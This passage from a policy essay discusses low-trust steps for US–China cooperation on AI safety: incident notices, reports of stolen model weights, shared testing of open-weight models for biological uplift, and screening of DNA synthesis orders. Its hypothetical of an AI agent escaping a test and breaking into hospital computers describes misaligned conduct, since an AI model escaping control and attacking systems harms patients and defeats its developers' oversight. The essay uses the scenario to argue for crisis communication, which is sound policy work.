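The United States and China are also close competitors in AI. American help with locks and alarms at Russian nuclear sites hardly affected the nuclear balance, because the United States and Russia each already had thousands of warheads. In AI, the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, are only months behind the best closed ones, so a country that learned its rival's training method or the weak points of its strongest model could gain an advantage.

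The AI dialogue is also vulnerable because it is part of the trade talks, so a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt it. Nunn–Lugar, by contrast, had its own law and budget. The current trade truce lasts until 10 January 2027. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they may decide whether to extend the truce.

### Steps that need little trust

Incident notices are the easiest place to start, because the governments have already agreed on a channel. Xiao warned that one country might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Suppose an American AI agent escaped from a test and began breaking into Chinese hospital computers. The United States could immediately send China a notice giving the time of the escape, the internet addresses the agent was using and the steps its developer was taking to stop it. China could check the addresses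 against its own records and see whether the attack ended.

A government could also use such a notice to blame a runaway agent for its own spies' work. The two sides should agree that a notice does not excuse the damage. They would also need to decide which events to report, and to send regular practice messages so staff know whom to call.

Notices about stolen weights would be harder to agree on. If the United States told China that thieves had taken a powerful model, Chinese intelligence might try to find the copy first. The American notice could leave out the names of the model and the suspected thieves, and describe only the kinds of attack to expect.

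Shared tests need more work, but neither country has to let the other into its laboratories, because both can download the same open-weight model. American and Chinese teams could agree on which ability to measure, each write their own questions, test the same model, and exchange scores and methods. They would keep the questions secret, because biological questions can themselves be dangerous and developers might train models on them.

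Suppose the American team found that amateurs completed three of ten laboratory steps without the model and six with it, while the Chinese team found that they completed three without it and four with it. The teams could check whether one group had different training or more time than the other. Each could also repeat the other's method with its own volunteers, so neither would have to accept the other's result on trust.

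These tests would cover the models that terrorists can already get, but not the strongest closed models. Either side could also keep an alarming result to itself.

The two governments could also act outside AI. Each could require its own DNA synthesis companies to check customers and refuse orders for dangerous sequences. With permission, each could then place harmless test orders with the other's companies and count the refusals. Neither country would have to reveal anything about its AI laboratories.
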